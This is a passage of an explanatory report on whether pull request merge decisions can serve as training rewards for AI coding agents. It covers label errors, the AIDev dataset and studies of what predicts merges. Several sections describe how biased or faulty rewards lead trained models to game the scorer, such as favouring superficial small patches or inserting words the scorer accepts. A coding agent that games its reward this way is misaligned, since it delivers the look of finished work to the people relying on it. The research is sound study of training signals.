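# Pull request merge decisions as reward labels for coding agents

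## What are pull requests and rewards?

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project's code. Someone with authority over the project either merges it, which makes the changes part of the shared code, or closes it. Most open-source projects do this on GitHub, a site that hosts code and keeps a public record of each proposal and its outcome. In *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model*, Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014) considered the arrangement new because it separates the contributors who write changes from the core team that decides which ones go in. Their copy of GitHub's data held 1.9 million pull requests by August 2013.

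Since 2025, a growing number of pull requests have come from coding agents, AI systems that take a task in plain language, edit the files, run the code and submit the result. Developers train these agents partly by scoring their attempts, and merge decisions look like a ready supply of scores. Working programmers have made millions of these decisions for their own reasons, at no cost to the developers. How well they would work as scores depends on what a merge decision reflects besides correct code.

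### One bug fix, from branch to decision

In an invented example, a small tool that reads spreadsheet files and prints a summary crashes on empty files. A user called Mira reports this as an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) and decides to fix it herself. She doesn't have permission to change the project's repository, the store of its code and history, so she makes a fork, which is her own copy. In the fork she creates a branch, a separate line of work. She adds three lines that return an empty table when the file has no rows, saves them as a commit, and opens a pull request asking the project to merge her branch into its main one. Regular team members usually skip the fork and create the branch in the shared repository.

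Within minutes, continuous integration (CI) starts. CI automatically builds and tests each proposed change. GitHub's *Continuous integration* mentions functional tests, security checks and linters, which check formatting, among the checks a project can run. The results appear in the pull request. Mira's change passes every check, but no existing test opens an empty file, so the pass shows only that she broke nothing the tests cover.

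Jonas, a maintainer (someone with authority to merge or close the project's pull requests), then reviews the code. He likes the fix but wants a warning message for the user and a test with an empty file, so he submits a review that requests changes. Mira adds a commit, CI runs again, and Jonas approves and merges the pull request. It could easily have been closed without being merged. Mira might never have replied, and Jonas might have closed it two months later while tidying up. Or he might have closed it on the first day because a colleague was already rewriting the file reader.

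GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* sets out who may act at each step. Each role below includes the powers of the ones above it.

| Action | Lowest role that may take it |
|---|---|
| Open a pull request from a fork, comment, submit a review | Read |
| Close or reopen anybody's pull request | Triage |
| Give an approval that counts where the project requires one | Write |
| Merge | Write |
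| Merge into a protected branch with no approval | Admin |

More people can therefore close a pull request than can merge it, and the submitter can always withdraw it too.

Most of the safeguards in Mira's story are optional. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a request for changes is "purely informational" unless the project has set a rule that makes it binding. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes rules that require a certain number of approvals, a pass from particular CI checks, or approval from whoever owns the affected files. By default, these rules don't apply to administrators. So a merged pull request may have had two approvals and a full test run, or the project's owner may have merged it without either.

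*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests, meaning those whose code an agent mainly wrote, from the first seven months of 2025. Only 24.2% received a formal review. Of the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening.

### What "merged", "closed" and "open" cover

These histories are usually turned into data with a merge label, which is 1 if the pull request was merged and 0 if it was closed without merging. A 1 is fairly unambiguous because the code is now in the project, but the meaning of a 0 is much less clear. GitHub's *Closing a pull request* recommends closing when a change is unnecessary or another branch offers a different solution, and neither reason necessarily implies a problem with the code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) read closed agent pull requests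 and found one that a larger pull request had absorbed, some aimed at the wrong branch, and some whose titles said not to merge them because they were only tests.

A pull request can be labeled 0 even when the project used its code. Gousios and colleagues explained that a maintainer can copy selected commits into the main branch by hand, or apply the text of the change as a new edit, without using GitHub's merge function. The pull request is then closed with no merge recorded.

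Pull requests are not always merged or closed by a person deciding at that moment. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a feature that merges a pull request once the required reviews and checks pass, and many projects run bots that close pull requests left inactive for too long. Russo avoids the phrase "decision time" because the available records do not separate automatic merges and closures from human ones.

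Some pull requests have no outcome yet. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that 71.5% of the same 33,596 pull requests were merged, 21.6% were closed without a merge and 6.9% were still open when data collection ended. Some of the open ones were drafts or forgotten, and others were new, since the last recorded closing event came less than four hours after the last pull request opened. An open pull request has no merge label, and researchers handle this differently. Nachuma and Zibran left open pull requests out when they modelled merge decisions, while *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) counted them as not merged. On the same data, leaving them out gives a merge rate of about 77%, and counting them as not merged gives 71.5%.

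The person who merges a pull request may also be the one who submitted it. GitHub does not let developers approve their own pull requests, or those they assigned to its agent, Copilot. But if no rule requires an approval, anyone with write access can merge their own work. Yoshioka and colleagues found that the same account had submitted and merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests and 57.63% of merged human ones. The share of agent pull requests merged by the developer who launched the agent is probably higher, because some agents submit through their own accounts. Merging your own work is normal on your own project, but such a merge does not reflect an independent opinion.

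### Rewards and labels

In reinforcement learning, an agent gets a task and produces a change, and some procedure scores the change with a number called the reward. The training software then adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at Mira's bug and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. A common method compares each attempt with that average, then makes the choices in the first and last attempts more probable and those in the other two less probable. Let θ be the parameters, x a task, y the change the agent produces and R(x, y) the reward. Training searches for the θ that maximises the average of R(x, y) over many tasks.

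The agent receives only the score, not the reason for it. If the second attempt scored 0 because its code was wrong, the adjustment makes the agent less likely to write wrong code. The adjustment is just as large if the attempt scored 0 because the reviewer was on holiday, but then it makes the agent less likely to repeat whatever the attempt contained, including any correct code.

A label differs from a reward, although the same 1 or 0 can serve as both. A label records a past event, such as the merging of pull request 512. A reward is the value a training procedure gives an agent for something the agent has just done. Old labels alone can't supply a reward for an agent's new change, because they record decisions about changes that other people or other agents wrote. To get that reward, a developer can submit the new change to a live project and wait for the maintainers' decision, or train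 a second model on old labels and use it to score the change.

Rewards for code can come from tests or from people. SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks built from GitHub issues, counts a task as solved when the agent's code passes tests that the agent cannot see. These scores are quick and easy to produce, and the same code gets the same score as long as the tests are stable. But they don't reflect anything the tests leave out, which in Mira's project included empty files. A person can notice that a fix is unreadable or that nobody wanted it, but people are slow and may disagree about the same code.

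A merge decision is a different kind of human judgement from a paid rating. When a company pays programmers to rate an agent's output, it asks them how good the output is. Jonas was instead deciding whether to accept these lines into his project, where he might have to maintain them for years, and he had other things to do that day.

### The same three lines, five different fates

In this report, a change is good if it is correct and an informed maintainer with enough time would want it in the project. A false merge is a decision to accept a change that is not good, and a false closure is a decision to reject one that is. At least five things can affect the merge decision. Invented cases, in which Mira sends the same three-line change to different projects or on different days, can illustrate each.

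The first is correctness. In Mira's project, the rest of the program can handle an empty table. In a second tool, a later step divides by the number of rows, so the same lines of code only move the crash to that step. The maintainer of that tool rightly closes the pull request.

Scope is what the project is meant to do. A third tool feeds an accounting system, and its maintainers want it to stop with an error on an empty file, because an empty file means something upstream has failed. They therefore don't want the lines, even though the lines work as intended.

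Conventions are a project's own rules about the form of a contribution. The maintainers of a fourth project would welcome the fix, but they require every change to include a changelog entry and a signed statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Mira never sees the reminder about these requirements, and the pull request lapses.

The decision can also depend on reviewers' workload. Jonas might have merged the fix within hours if it had arrived in a quiet week. But if it had arrived just before a release, behind two hundred other pull requests, a bot could have closed it after sixty days without anyone opening it.

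Jonas's decision depends partly on how much he trusts the submitter. He needs only to glance at a three-line change from a colleague with forty merged fixes. If the same change comes from an account created yesterday, in a month when new accounts have already sent him a dozen worthless submissions, he may close it unread.

A reward should reflect correctness and scope because they are part of what makes a change good. The maintainer's workload has nothing to do with the change. Trust and conventions are harder to classify. An author's track record is reasonable evidence when a maintainer cannot check everything, but it is evidence about the author rather than the code. A missing changelog entry is a real defect by the project's own standards, but it takes only a minute to fix.

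### The AIDev dataset

Much of what researchers know about agent pull requests comes from one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It covers pull requests in public GitHub repositories up to 1 August 2025 by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Russo counts 930,292 pull requests in the full release, while Li and colleagues report 932,791, both across 116,211 repositories. The difference is under 0.3% and does not affect the rest of this report.

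AIDev has basic facts such as title, dates, outcome and submitter for every pull request in the full set. It has reviews, comments, changed lines and event histories only for a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark, and a rough sign of popularity). The percentages above come from this subset, whose pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 14,450 pull requests in the subset that add features, 8,106 that fix bugs and 3,887 that change documentation.

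The five agents receive work in different ways, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes, and they differ in whose account submits the result. The counts and merge rates below come from Ehsani and colleagues, with open pull requests counted as not merged.

| Agent | How a developer starts it | Submitting account | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | directly, from an editor, terminal or program | developer's | 21,799 | 82.6% |
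| GitHub Copilot | by assigning it an issue | agent's own | 4,970 | 43.0% |
| Devin | through Slack or a web page | agent's own | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| Cursor | as for Codex | developer's | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | as for Codex | developer's | 459 | 59.0% |

Codex accounts for 65% of the subset, so an average over all agents mostly reflects Codex. Without it, the merge rate drops from 71.5% to 51%. Because OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025, most of the data comes from the last eleven weeks of the period. The agents worked in different repositories, for different people, on different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank their skill.

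AIDev's compilers identified agent pull requests by bot accounts, labels that the agents' platforms attach, and traces in the commits, so the dataset lacks agent work that developers submitted without any of these signs. It also lacks projects that forbid AI contributions, as Yoshioka and colleagues point out. A companion set for comparison contains 6,618 human pull requests, which *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates to January to June 2025. Some papers use an earlier release, from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) by the same three researchers. It held 456,535 pull requests and set the threshold for popular repositories at 500 stars, so its figures do not match the later ones.

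Researchers still use AIDev, and *VeeReview* (October 2026) draws its sample of agent pull requests from it. But coding agents have improved a great deal since July 2025, and the merge rates in the table are for early versions of these products. The evidence on how maintainers decide is probably less outdated, though the volume of agent submissions they face has also changed.

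## How does a merge become a reward, and when do its errors mislead training?

A developer can use pull requests to train a coding agent in at least four ways. The agent can imitate merged code, or it can receive a reward for writing code that resembles a merged change, a reward when maintainers merge its own pull request, or a score from a second model trained on past outcomes. Maintainers' mistakes affect each method differently, and the first two make no use of pull requests that were closed without being merged.

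### Merged code as an example or a reference

In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Clean-PR, a set of examples they built for models to imitate. They collected 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 GitHub repositories and kept 3.05 million. Their filters flagged 38.1% of the originals for changing no core source file, 25.1% as suspected bot activity and 24.5% as unmerged or not approved, with some overlap. They rewrote each remaining change as a list of edits, each with a passage to find and its replacement, and checked that the edits reproduced the merged files exactly.

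In this kind of training, the model reads the description, any linked issue and the old code, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the merged edits more probable, without using a reward. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, this way, then fine-tuned it on worked examples of issue-solving. It solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, against 17.6% for the same model with the fine-tuning alone. An older way of preparing GitHub data, with about as much text, gave 20.4%, so the preparation mattered a great deal. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of dropping unmerged pull requests.

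The filters also determine which changes the model sees. For the final training set of 2.0 million pull requests, Zhu and colleagues dropped those that modified more than five core files. This and their other limits cut the average number of modified files from 3.0 to 1.7. The model also sees no changes that maintainers reject. If maintainers often reject some kind of good change, the model just sees fewer examples of it.

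Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used merged code as a reference instead. Their model reads an issue and the surrounding code, reasons about the problem and writes its own change. A short program then compares this with the change that the project merged, and computes the reward R:

- R = −1 if the output breaks the required format
- R = 2M / T otherwise

M is the number of characters that match between the two texts, and T is the total number of characters in both. An identical change scores 1 and a change with nothing in common scores 0. Wei and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on this reward, and it solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

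Scoring attempts by their text similarity to the merged fix adds errors that the maintainers didn't cause. Suppose Mira's merged fix for the empty-file crash is 100 characters long and tests whether the number of rows equals zero. An attempt that tests whether it does *not* equal zero would break the program for every file that has rows, but it might differ by only one character and score 0.99. Another attempt might fix the crash correctly in a different function and score 0.3.

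### Merge outcomes as a reward

Rewarding an agent for live merges is slow and fits badly with the usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The earlier example of Mira's bug used a simple form of GRPO, comparing each of four attempts with their average. If merges were the reward, Jonas would have to review four rival fixes for the same bug. He would merge at most one, so at least three would score 0 even if all four were good.

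Training on other kinds of live feedback presents the same difficulty. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement learning framework RLinf, explains that each user request typically yields one response and one decision to accept or reject it, so GRPO no longer applies. Developers must then replace GRPO's group average with another estimate of how well an average attempt would have done.

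A model trained on outcomes can score any number of attempts at the same task without waiting for a merge decision, including changes that no maintainer will read. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, which they call a critic, on records from the coding agent OpenHands. They divided users' conversations with the agent into 151,837 segments, each containing one request and the work that followed. Only 6% of the segments had a merge label. All segments that contributed to the same pull request received the same label, even if later work had overwritten their code.

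Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second label, code survival, the share of a segment's lines still present in the final merged change. It was available for only 4% of segments, but critics trained on it were consistently better at distinguishing successes from failures than critics trained on merges.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (May 2025) says the company trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. It describes a primary goal of the training as producing code that mirrors "human style and PR preferences", and reports that codex-1 wrote cleaner patches than OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 and that these were ready for human review. OpenAI used the same phrase about a successor model in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (September 2025).

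Neither document explains where the preferences came from. OpenAI could have rewarded resemblance to merged code, paid programmers to compare patches, or trained a scoring model on merges and closures.

No laboratory appears to have said publicly since then that it rewards an agent for merges. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on users' live responses. Cognition has adjusted a training reward to match how users behaved in internal trials. Neither company mentions merges in these accounts. The OpenHands critic is the clearest public case of a developer training on merge labels, but its developers got better results from a different label.

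### Constant error rates

Let q be the probability that a change is good, in the sense defined earlier. Let α be the false merge rate, the probability that maintainers merge a change that is not good. Let β be the false closure rate, the probability that they close a good one. These definitions exclude pull requests that are still open.

A merge can happen in two ways. The change may be good, with probability q, and the maintainers accept it, with probability 1 − β. Or it may not be good, with probability 1 − q, and they merge it anyway, with probability α. Adding the two gives:

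P(merge) = (1 − β)q + α(1 − q) = α + (1 − α − β)q

If α and β are the same for every change, the merge rate is a linear function of q that starts at α and has a slope of 1 − α − β. With illustrative values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the merge rate is 0.2 + 0.5q. Changes that are good 40% of the time are then merged 40% of the time, and changes that are good 60% of the time are merged 50% of the time. The better group still gets more reward on average, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 10.

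Halving the lead roughly quadruples the data needed to detect it, because the random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. A developer with perfect labels would need about 48 outcomes of each kind for the gap between 40% and 60% to be twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error). Merge labels with these error rates raise that number to about 196.

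The merge rate alone isn't enough to determine the error rates α and β. About 77% of the decided agent pull requests in the curated AIDev subset were merged. That rate would result if maintainers made no mistakes and 77% of the changes were good, but also if α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and 67.5% of the changes were good. Measuring the error rates requires a separate judgement of which changes were good.

Statisticians call the slope Youden's J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived its effect on training with GRPO. When J is above 0, good answers gradually displace bad ones, and errors affect only the speed. When J is 0, the agent learns nothing. When J is below 0, training makes the agent worse. For merges, a negative J would mean that maintainers accept bad changes more often than good ones. Rad and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with deliberately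 falsified rewards. Its accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Developers eventually stop training, so slower learning can also mean a worse final result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, reports that the score in Rad's experiment was 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

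Gupta and Joshi also point out that J is the exact scaling factor only when training subtracts the group average and makes no other adjustment. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of their spread. Under Rad's formula, α = 0.2 and β = 0.3 cut the average advantage of good attempts over bad ones to half its error-free size when half the attempts are good, and to less than a third when 90% are good. The same error rates therefore slow an agent's learning more once most of its attempts are good.

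Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate quite a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and inverted the test results for whole groups of attempts, chosen at random. With inversion rates up to 20%, the average test score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached without inversions, although the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of almost 3 points. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% and above performance dropped substantially.

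Inverting the rewards of individual attempts did more damage than inverting those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4 with individual inversions and 89.1 with group inversions, though the 86.4 comes from only two runs. The amount of error that training tolerates also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model whose training collapsed with 30% random errors, where J was still 0.4.

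When a model imitates merged code instead, even constant errors do not average out. With α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and q = 0.5, maintainers merge 45% of changes, and 22% of those merged are not good. The model learns from these too, and a larger dataset would contain the same proportion of them.

### Error rates that depend on the change

When the error rates α and β are constant, the label's errors are only noise, unrelated to features of the change such as its size or author. When the rates vary with such a feature, the label is biased. Reviewers might skim small changes and approve many they should reject, but put off large ones until a bot closes them. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

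| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is good (q) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| False merge rate (α) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| False closure rate (β) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Slope (1 − α − β) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(merge) | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The small change is less likely to be good, yet its average reward is 0.28 higher. The slopes are equal, so the reversal comes entirely from the false merge rates. Their difference raises the small change's average reward by 0.40 relative to the large change's, and the large change's better quality offsets only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of that.

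More data can't fix this distortion. Going from 100 to 10,000 outcomes of each kind cuts the standard error of each merge rate from about 0.05 to about 0.005, which only makes the developer surer that small changes earn more reward. A developer who knows α and β for each size can correct the distortion with a formula, but one who knows only their overall values can't.

The overall rates can look reassuring. In a collection with equal numbers of small and large changes, α would be about 0.39 and β about 0.35, so J would be 0.27 and, under Rad's rule, the agent should learn. It would learn to write better changes of both sizes, because a good change gets more reward than a bad one of the same size, but it would also shift towards small changes.

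The harm from this shift depends on the task. In the table, a good small change earns 0.9 on average, a bad small one 0.5, a good large one 0.5 and a bad large one 0.1. If three lines are enough to fix a bug, the reward pushes the agent towards a good three-line fix, which does no harm. If the bug needs a redesign, no good small change exists, and a superficial patch earns as much as a good redesign. The patch is also much easier to write, so an agent that often fails at redesigns will earn more by patching.

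A biased label misleads the agent only if training compares changes that the bias affects differently. Suppose one project merges almost everything and another closes almost everything. If the agent attempts the same task several times and every attempt is scored by that project's standards, the project's leniency raises all the scores equally, and subtracting their average removes the effect. But live merges usually provide only one attempt per task, so training has to compare it with attempts at other tasks. Unless the developer adjusts for each project's usual merge rate, training will then reinforce whatever the agent happened to do in the lenient project.

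### What biased rewards do in training

Researchers need to know which answers are right to measure the effect of a faulty reward, so the experiments so far mostly use arithmetic and short programs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They started with a scoring program that was always correct, then added specific errors to it.

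Random scoring errors mostly slowed learning. A rule that rejected correct answers written in a common format had the same effect, because the models soon dropped the format and kept improving. False acceptances tied to a particular word did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the scorer accepted any response containing "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with correct scoring. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

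The models' answers explain the difference. Those rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends largely on how often the model already shows the rewarded habit and whether that habit tends to go with right answers. By this reasoning, if maintainers favour small changes, the damage depends on how often the agent already writes small changes and how good they are compared with its larger ones.

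The overall error rate was a poor guide to how much the errors harmed training. In one test, the scorer accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the rule to accept errors in only one direction, the scorer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse.

False closures could do more harm in software than false rejections did in these experiments. The models lost nothing by dropping a format because they could write the same answer another way, but a coding agent that learns to avoid large changes fails tasks that require them.

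Errors that nobody planted did less harm in one study. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used roughly a hundred different tests per task. Weak tests like the original ones accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors do not cancel out as random ones do. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang audited had real bugs. Yet the models trained with these tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than the models trained with the larger set, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps.

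Zhang found many different wrong programs and no sign that the model had learned to exploit the tests, possibly because the gaps in the tests differed from task to task and no single habit was rewarded everywhere. Larger models or longer training might give a different result. A preference for small changes would be more like Egashira's keywords, because an agent can make its changes smaller in almost any task.

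## What predicts whether a pull request is merged?

To find out whether maintainers' errors vary with features such as the size of a change, researchers first need to know how merged pull requests differ from closed ones. Some have asked maintainers, and others have fitted statistical models to records of millions of decisions. The strongest predictors in those models are mostly things maintainers don't mention.

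### What maintainers say they look for

Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues (2015), in *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development*, surveyed 749 people who decide on pull requests on GitHub. They wrote to maintainers of 3,150 projects that had received at least one pull request a week in 2013. They reported a response rate of 23%, but 35% of the answers came from people who got the link elsewhere, so only about 15% of those invited replied.

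In an open survey question, 324 respondents described what decides whether they accept a change. Quality ranked first, which for them included code style and documentation as well as sound code. Fit ranked second, meaning whether the project wants the change and whether it suits the technical design. Tests also mattered, both new ones in the pull request and a clean run of the existing ones. The submitter's track record ranked low, although some respondents mentioned reputation when asked how they judge quality.

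Survey respondents also gave their top three reasons for rejecting pull requests. Technical quality appeared in 85% of answers, failing tests in 55% and breaches of project conventions in 48%. These answers suggest that merge decisions mostly reflect correctness, scope and conventions, but maintainers may not know what influences their decisions. When Gousios and colleagues read a sample of closed pull requests in 2014, they attributed only 13% of the closures to a faulty implementation.

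### Three features that seemed to be enough

That 2014 study also tried to predict merge decisions. It covered 166,884 pull requests in 291 projects written in Python, Java, Ruby or Scala. Maintainers had merged 84.7% of them, counting merges made without GitHub's merge function.

Gousios and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a pull request would be merged from 15 of its features. The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.94, which means that it would score a randomly chosen merged pull request above a randomly chosen unmerged one 94% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

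Three of the features were enough to reach the same AUC:

- the number of commits to the affected files in the previous three months
- the size of the project in lines of code
- the number of files the pull request changed

The strongest predictor was whether a pull request changed code under active development, and Gousios and colleagues concluded that maintainers favour such changes. The features that maintainers stressed in a later survey were poor predictors. Maintainers merged 83% of the pull requests that touched test code, about the same as the average. The submitter's past success rate added little to the prediction, which is consistent with the low rank that maintainers gave it.

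These three features may reveal little about maintainers' judgement. The forest was right 86% of the time, but always predicting a merge would have been right 84.7% of the time. The AUC is more impressive, but Gousios and colleagues split the data at random, so pull requests from the same project and month ended up in both the training set and the test set. Few projects have exactly the same number of lines, and the number changes slowly, so a forest could use the line count to identify a project and predict its maintainers' usual decision. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features and can't easily identify projects this way, reached an AUC of only 0.75.

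### Five factors in 3.3 million decisions

*Pull Request Decisions Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger study. It took 94 factors from 26 earlier papers and added one more, whether the submitter also made the decision. The data covered 3,347,937 merged or closed pull requests in 11,230 projects, up to June 2019. After dropping factors that overlapped or applied only in special cases, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with 46 factors. The model had an AUC of 0.82 on the most recent tenth of the data.

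They reported two numbers for each factor, one of which is an odds ratio. The odds of a merge are its probability divided by the probability of no merge, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. The odds ratio is what the odds are multiplied by when a factor rises by one standard deviation. For the time a pull request stays open, measured on a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 0.61. If a pull request has odds of 4, a similar one that stays open one standard deviation longer has odds of 2.44, or a 71% chance.

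The other number is the factor's share of explained variance. It reflects how much worse the model fits without that factor, as a percentage of the total for all factors. The shares divide up only the variance that the model explains, so a share of 31% doesn't mean that the factor determines 31% of decisions.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pull Request Decision Explained*, an earlier version of the paper, listed the results in full. These are the five largest:

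| Factor | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| The submitter also made the decision | 0.52 | 31.2% |
| Time from opening to closing | 0.61 | 21.1% |
| Earlier reviews in the project by whoever decided | 1.53 | 13.5% |
| At least one comment | 0.63 | 12.0% |
| Submitter belongs to the core team | 1.29 | 5.3% |

Together they account for about 83% of the explained variance, and none of them describes the code. The number of changed lines and the presence of tests explain almost nothing. The three features from 2014 together account for less than 1%. Recent activity in the affected files accounted for 7% before June 2016 but for none by the last year of the data.

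Among pull requests that used continuous integration, those with a higher percentage of failed builds were less likely to be merged, which supports what maintainers said about tests. This percentage accounted for 18% of the explained variance, and an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 35% lower odds of a merge. Adding tests to a pull request, however, seems to make little difference to its chances.

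The submitter made the decision in 43.6% of these pull requests. The others are more relevant to a reward because someone else had to accept the change. When Zhang and colleagues modelled those separately, the time a pull request stayed open accounted for 44% of the explained variance, the presence of comments for 27% and the number of commits for 10%. Core-team membership fell to 1%, and the experience of the person deciding fell to zero. Most of the explained variance therefore came from events after submission.

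### Why projects seem to matter in one study and not in another

Project-level factors, such as a project's age, size and number of open pull requests, accounted for only about 1% of the explained variance. The model also gave each project its own baseline (a random effect), which absorbs any general tendency to merge or close pull requests. The 1% is therefore only what the measured features add beyond that baseline, and it doesn't show that maintainers across projects decide in much the same way.

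Dey and Mockus (2020), in *Effect of Technical and Social Factors on Pull Request Quality*, studied 470,925 closed pull requests to 3,349 popular packages on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code. Maintainers had merged 61.6% of the pull requests. In a logistic regression with 17 measures, the strongest predictor was the share of earlier pull requests that the same repository had accepted. They estimate that a pull request to a repository that has accepted 90% of earlier ones has about 3.8 times the odds of being merged as a similar one to a repository that has accepted 50%.

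Dey and Mockus also trained a random forest on the oldest 70% of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, which is a stricter test than a random split. Its AUC was again 0.94. Time open was the most important predictor, followed by the repository's past acceptance rate, the number of pull requests it had received, and measures of the change's size. Whether the pull request contained tests made no significant difference, but they only checked whether the description mentioned tests.

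Zhang and colleagues included each project's leniency in that project's baseline and left it out of the shares, while Dey and Mockus counted it as a predictor, so the two studies don't really disagree about projects.

### Deciding on one's own pull request

In the most recent large comparison, Yoshioka and colleagues fitted separate logistic regressions to the human and coding-agent pull requests in their AIDev data, 40,214 in all. They grouped 64 features into six families and measured how much explanatory power each model lost without each family. Submitter attributes accounted for 69% of the total in the human model and 76% in the agent model. Reviews and discussion came second, with 7% and 5%. The size of the change and its commits accounted for about 4% in both.

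When the submitter also made the merge decision, the odds of a merge were 219 times higher for human pull requests and 5,419 times higher for agent ones. Dey and Mockus warn that odds ratios can exaggerate effects when an outcome is as common as merging, but even as probabilities these effects are very large. They would raise a 50% chance of merging to 99.5% for human pull requests and 99.98% for agent ones.

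Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, that a pull request is less likely to be merged when its submitter makes the decision. Their odds ratio of 0.52 is for a change of one standard deviation, and going from somebody else's decision to the submitter's own is a change of about two standard deviations. The odds ratio for the full change is therefore about 0.27, which lowers a 90% chance of a merge to about 71%. The arrival of agents can't explain why the two studies disagree, because Yoshioka and colleagues found a large increase for human pull requests too.

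The definitions explain more. Zhang and colleagues looked only at pull requests with an outcome and counted whoever merged or closed each one as the decider. A submitter who gives up and withdraws a pull request has therefore decided on it. Submitters without the right to merge can still withdraw, so this group includes many abandoned changes. The raw merge rates show the effect:

| | Submitter decided | Somebody else decided |
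|---|---|---|
| With comments | 74.5% | 82.1% |
| Without comments | 88.3% | 93.3% |

Yoshioka and colleagues also included open pull requests, but they don't explain whom they coded as the decider of those, or whether a submitter who withdrew a pull request counted as its decider. They may have used GitHub's record of who merged each pull request. That record is empty for unmerged pull requests, so none of them could count as decided by the submitter, and the feature would largely repeat the outcome it is supposed to predict.

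The size of the odds ratios supports this. Submitters merged 58% of the merged human pull requests themselves. Ignoring the model's other features, a ratio of 219 then implies that only about 0.6% of the unmerged ones counted as the submitter's own decision. For agents, the figure would be 0.06%, or about six of 9,600 pull requests. It is hard to believe that developers so rarely close their own agents' failed attempts. In Zhang's data, submitters withdrew 12% to 26% of the pull requests they decided on, depending on whether there were comments.

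The models that Yoshioka and colleagues fitted to individual agents also suggest that the feature mostly records that a merge took place. The AUC was 0.997 for Codex, 0.969 for Cursor and 0.904 for Claude Code, which submit through the developer's account. It was only 0.775 for Copilot and 0.810 for Devin, whose own accounts rarely do the merging. The most important family of features for Copilot was the size of the change and its commits, and for Devin it was reviews and discussion.

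The models differ as well. Zhang and colleagues held core-team membership and the decider's reviewing experience constant. Both are closely tied to the right to merge, so the estimates for those two factors include some of the advantage of having that right. They also gave each project its own baseline, which Yoshioka and colleagues don't mention doing. But even the raw merge rates in Zhang's data are lower when submitters decide on their own pull requests, so the modelling can't be the main reason for the conflict.

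Zhang's result partly measures how often people withdraw their own changes, and Yoshioka's may record little more than who pressed the merge button. Neither measures how lenient people are towards their own work. This one feature probably accounts for much of the 69% and 76% for submitter attributes, so those figures are weak evidence that maintainers judge the person rather than the code.

### Why a predictor is not a cause

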